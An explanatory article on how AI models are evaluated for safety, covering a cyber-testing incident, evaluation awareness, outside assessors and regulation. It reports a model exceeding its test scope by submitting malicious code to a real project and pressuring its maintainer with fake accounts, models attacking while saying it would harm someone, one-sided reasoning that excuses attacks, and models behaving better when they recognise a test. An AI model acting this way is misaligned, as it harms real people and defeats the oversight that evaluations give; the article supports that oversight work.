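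In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. Its staff graded the results by hand, and no model met the standard they expect of an employee on any task. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, much as language-model graders do. If a company let such a model choose between its own draft of a safety report and an employee's more critical draft, the model might well choose its own even if the employee's was better.

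People, as well as AI systems, make mistakes that make their results look better than they are. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The argument relied partly on a survey about how people used one of those models. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic had counted a missing response to one question as a negative response. It also criticized the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options. METR considered the report's own evidence "inadequate to establish" that the risk was very low. It agreed with that conclusion only because of other evidence, some of it from after the model's release.

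METR could find these problems because it saw more than the public did. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists evidence from an earlier review, including five passages missing from the public version of that report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. An AI reviewer with the raw survey data could have caught the miscounted survey response, but neither an AI nor a person could have caught it by reading only the finished report.

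### When a model recognizes the test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. The model had internet access and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

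Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested how much that mattered by rerunning the task from just before the attack. This time an AI simulated all the responses, so nothing reached the real internet. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

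When the researchers asked the model, though, it usually answered correctly that an attack would harm a real person. Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where they had answered that an attack would cause harm. The result depended partly on the wording of the question. When the question was just whether the maintainer was real, only three of the models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. Still, a company that tests safety by asking its model questions may get the right answers from a model that acts badly, and if safe and unsafe models answer equally well, a correct answer is no evidence of safety.

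The models' reasoning was unreliable too. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid reason that the models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. All 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which made the attack seem acceptable. These one-sided errors are dangerous when another AI grades the transcript, because a grader that relies on the tested model's account may find nothing wrong with the attack. Graders should therefore judge the model's actions from the log.

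A model can also correctly recognize that it is being tested and behave better as a result. The researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this comparison because it recognized the simulation too often for them to trust the results. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked, but its reasoning more often mentioned that someone might be testing its alignment. The researchers think this may partly explain its improvement over earlier Claude models. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognized the test.

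The difference matters a great deal to anyone weighing a clean result. Suppose a safe model never misbehaves, while an unsafe one does so in 5% of the situations where it could cause harm. A company tests its model on 100 scenarios and finds nothing. If the model can't recognize any of them as tests, an unsafe model would have only a 0.6% chance of such a clean record, and the likelihood ratio is about 170. If an unsafe model would recognize 80 of the scenarios and behave well in those, only 20 could reveal anything. Its chance of a clean record is then

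0.95^20 ≈ 36%

and the ratio falls to 2.8. If it would recognize 98 of them, the ratio is 1.1, and the clean record is worth almost nothing.

Running more scenarios would help only if the model didn't recognize the new ones as tests. If one AI wrote them all, they may share a feature that reveals they are tests, and 10,000 scenarios could be as uninformative as 100. The company should therefore state, next to each clean result, how often the model mentioned that it might be in a test. That figure is a minimum for how often the model suspected a test, because it can suspect one without saying so.

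Bad behavior in a test keeps most of its value as evidence even if the model says the situation is simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting such behavior because some models also say this in real use. Mythos 5, for example, said it about a situation involving a real person.

Testers can make their tests harder for models to recognize. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes simulated tasks that none of the tested models could reliably tell apart from real use. That was in April 2026, and newer models will probably need more realistic tests. AI companies have an advantage in building these tests because they hold the records of real use that the tests have to imitate.

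### What outside assessors may see and publish

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let outsiders work inside their companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before its release is too late, because some of the most severe risks may arise while the company is training the model or using it internally. Apollo tests AI models for deceptive behavior and hopes to do more of this work inside AI companies, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But the argument is sound for any danger that a model poses before its release.

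In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a six-person team from METR had started to receive employee-like access. METR publishes its own conclusions, and Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can, however, require METR to redact certain sensitive information. Other evaluators at Anthropic have less access and narrower rights to publish.

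OpenAI followed in November. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* set up four narrower projects:

| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports |
| METR | Misbehavior during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Its findings, subject to redaction |
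| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A report on released models only |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

What these assessors can find depends heavily on the details of their arrangement with the company. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. Under terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

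In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that the assessors can't read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluation yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

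Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* openly states the pilot's limits. The nonprofit has six weeks and says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves which staff may take part and decides on requests for further access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. Transluce will examine at least one model that only OpenAI uses, but results about such models go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and can't be published. The public will therefore learn nothing from this project about internal use, where Apollo expects some of the worst risks.

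Redaction can also remove most of the useful evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to rely on METR's judgment about the evidence they would most want to check. By contrast, in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR said that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted it.

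Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on the companies' alignment tests. Auditors therefore have no agreed standard to check the companies' claims against, which makes it more important for other researchers to see the evidence.

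Financial ties can also weaken an evaluator's independence. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Accenture also helps its clients adopt Claude, so a harsh verdict could lose it both evaluation work and client work. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, equipment and workspace. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's project looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion.

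Even unpaid assessors depend on the company for future access. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details, which gives Transluce a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. A regulator should give more weight to an outside assessment if the company can't end the assessor's access after an unfavorable report.

### The companies' case for testing their own models

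AI companies can fairly reply that outside assessors know less, work more slowly and lack the companies' equipment. Anthropic points out that some of its safety information could help malicious actors or competitors, so it can't publish everything. An assessor without access to a model's early versions, training data and written reasoning may miss problems that an employee would notice quickly.

Outside review has been slow. METR published its review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report in May. In November, METR assessed models from 15 July in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them had been low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning. Coming nearly four months late, that finding was of little use to anyone deciding whether to release those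 models.

AI testers can also run far more tests than people can. A person who wrote and graded 20 scenarios a day would need two years of working days to get through 10,000, while a company could run that many on its own computers overnight. Larger numbers of tests make rare failures easier to find. If a model misbehaves in one of every 1,000 situations, 100 tests have about a 10% chance of revealing it, and 10,000 have a better than 99.99% chance, provided that the grader recognizes the failure and the model doesn't detect that it is being tested.

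These are good reasons for companies to test their models with AI, but not for others to rely on the results alone. The company decides how much access outsiders get, so their lack of access is a weak reason for it to exclude them. AISI's work shows that outsiders can have the skill. AISI built 100 simulated scenarios, ran them on eight recent models, and published a less flattering explanation of the newest Claude model's improvement than the one its developer preferred.

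The company's AI could generate and run most of the tests, while an outside assessor adds a few hundred secret scenarios, plants known failures among the transcripts and has people grade a random sample. This would delay a release by days rather than months if the assessor were already working inside the company. The assessor should also be free to choose which intermediate versions of the model to test, because the company could avoid the worst ones if it chose them itself.

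### What the law requires

So far, most outside assessment depends on promises by the companies. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic signed in 2026, AI companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, but the companies largely negotiate the terms directly with the assessors.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to evaluate their most capable general-purpose models, and it lets the European Commission carry out its own evaluations or appoint independent experts to do so. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, also calls for independent evaluators to test these models. A company can skip this if it shows that the new model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none. The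 first exception is risky because the evidence for it will come mostly from the company's own tests.

American state law mainly requires disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also state how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none could apparently comply by saying so. The law also requires developers to send the state government summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, which the public reports of embedded assessors may leave out. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach.

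Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three federal proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They are Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. None is law. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, so AI companies would have to apply for it as drug companies do. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

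A regulator whose approval is required can refuse it, but may not know when to refuse if it has only the company's own tests to go on. Government evaluators could supply the missing evidence. They wouldn't need the company's invitation, and they could read what it had redacted from public reports, as drug regulators read confidential manufacturing methods. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, and companies will have released many more models by then. In the meantime, AI companies could give their assessors' unredacted reports to a government body such as AISI.
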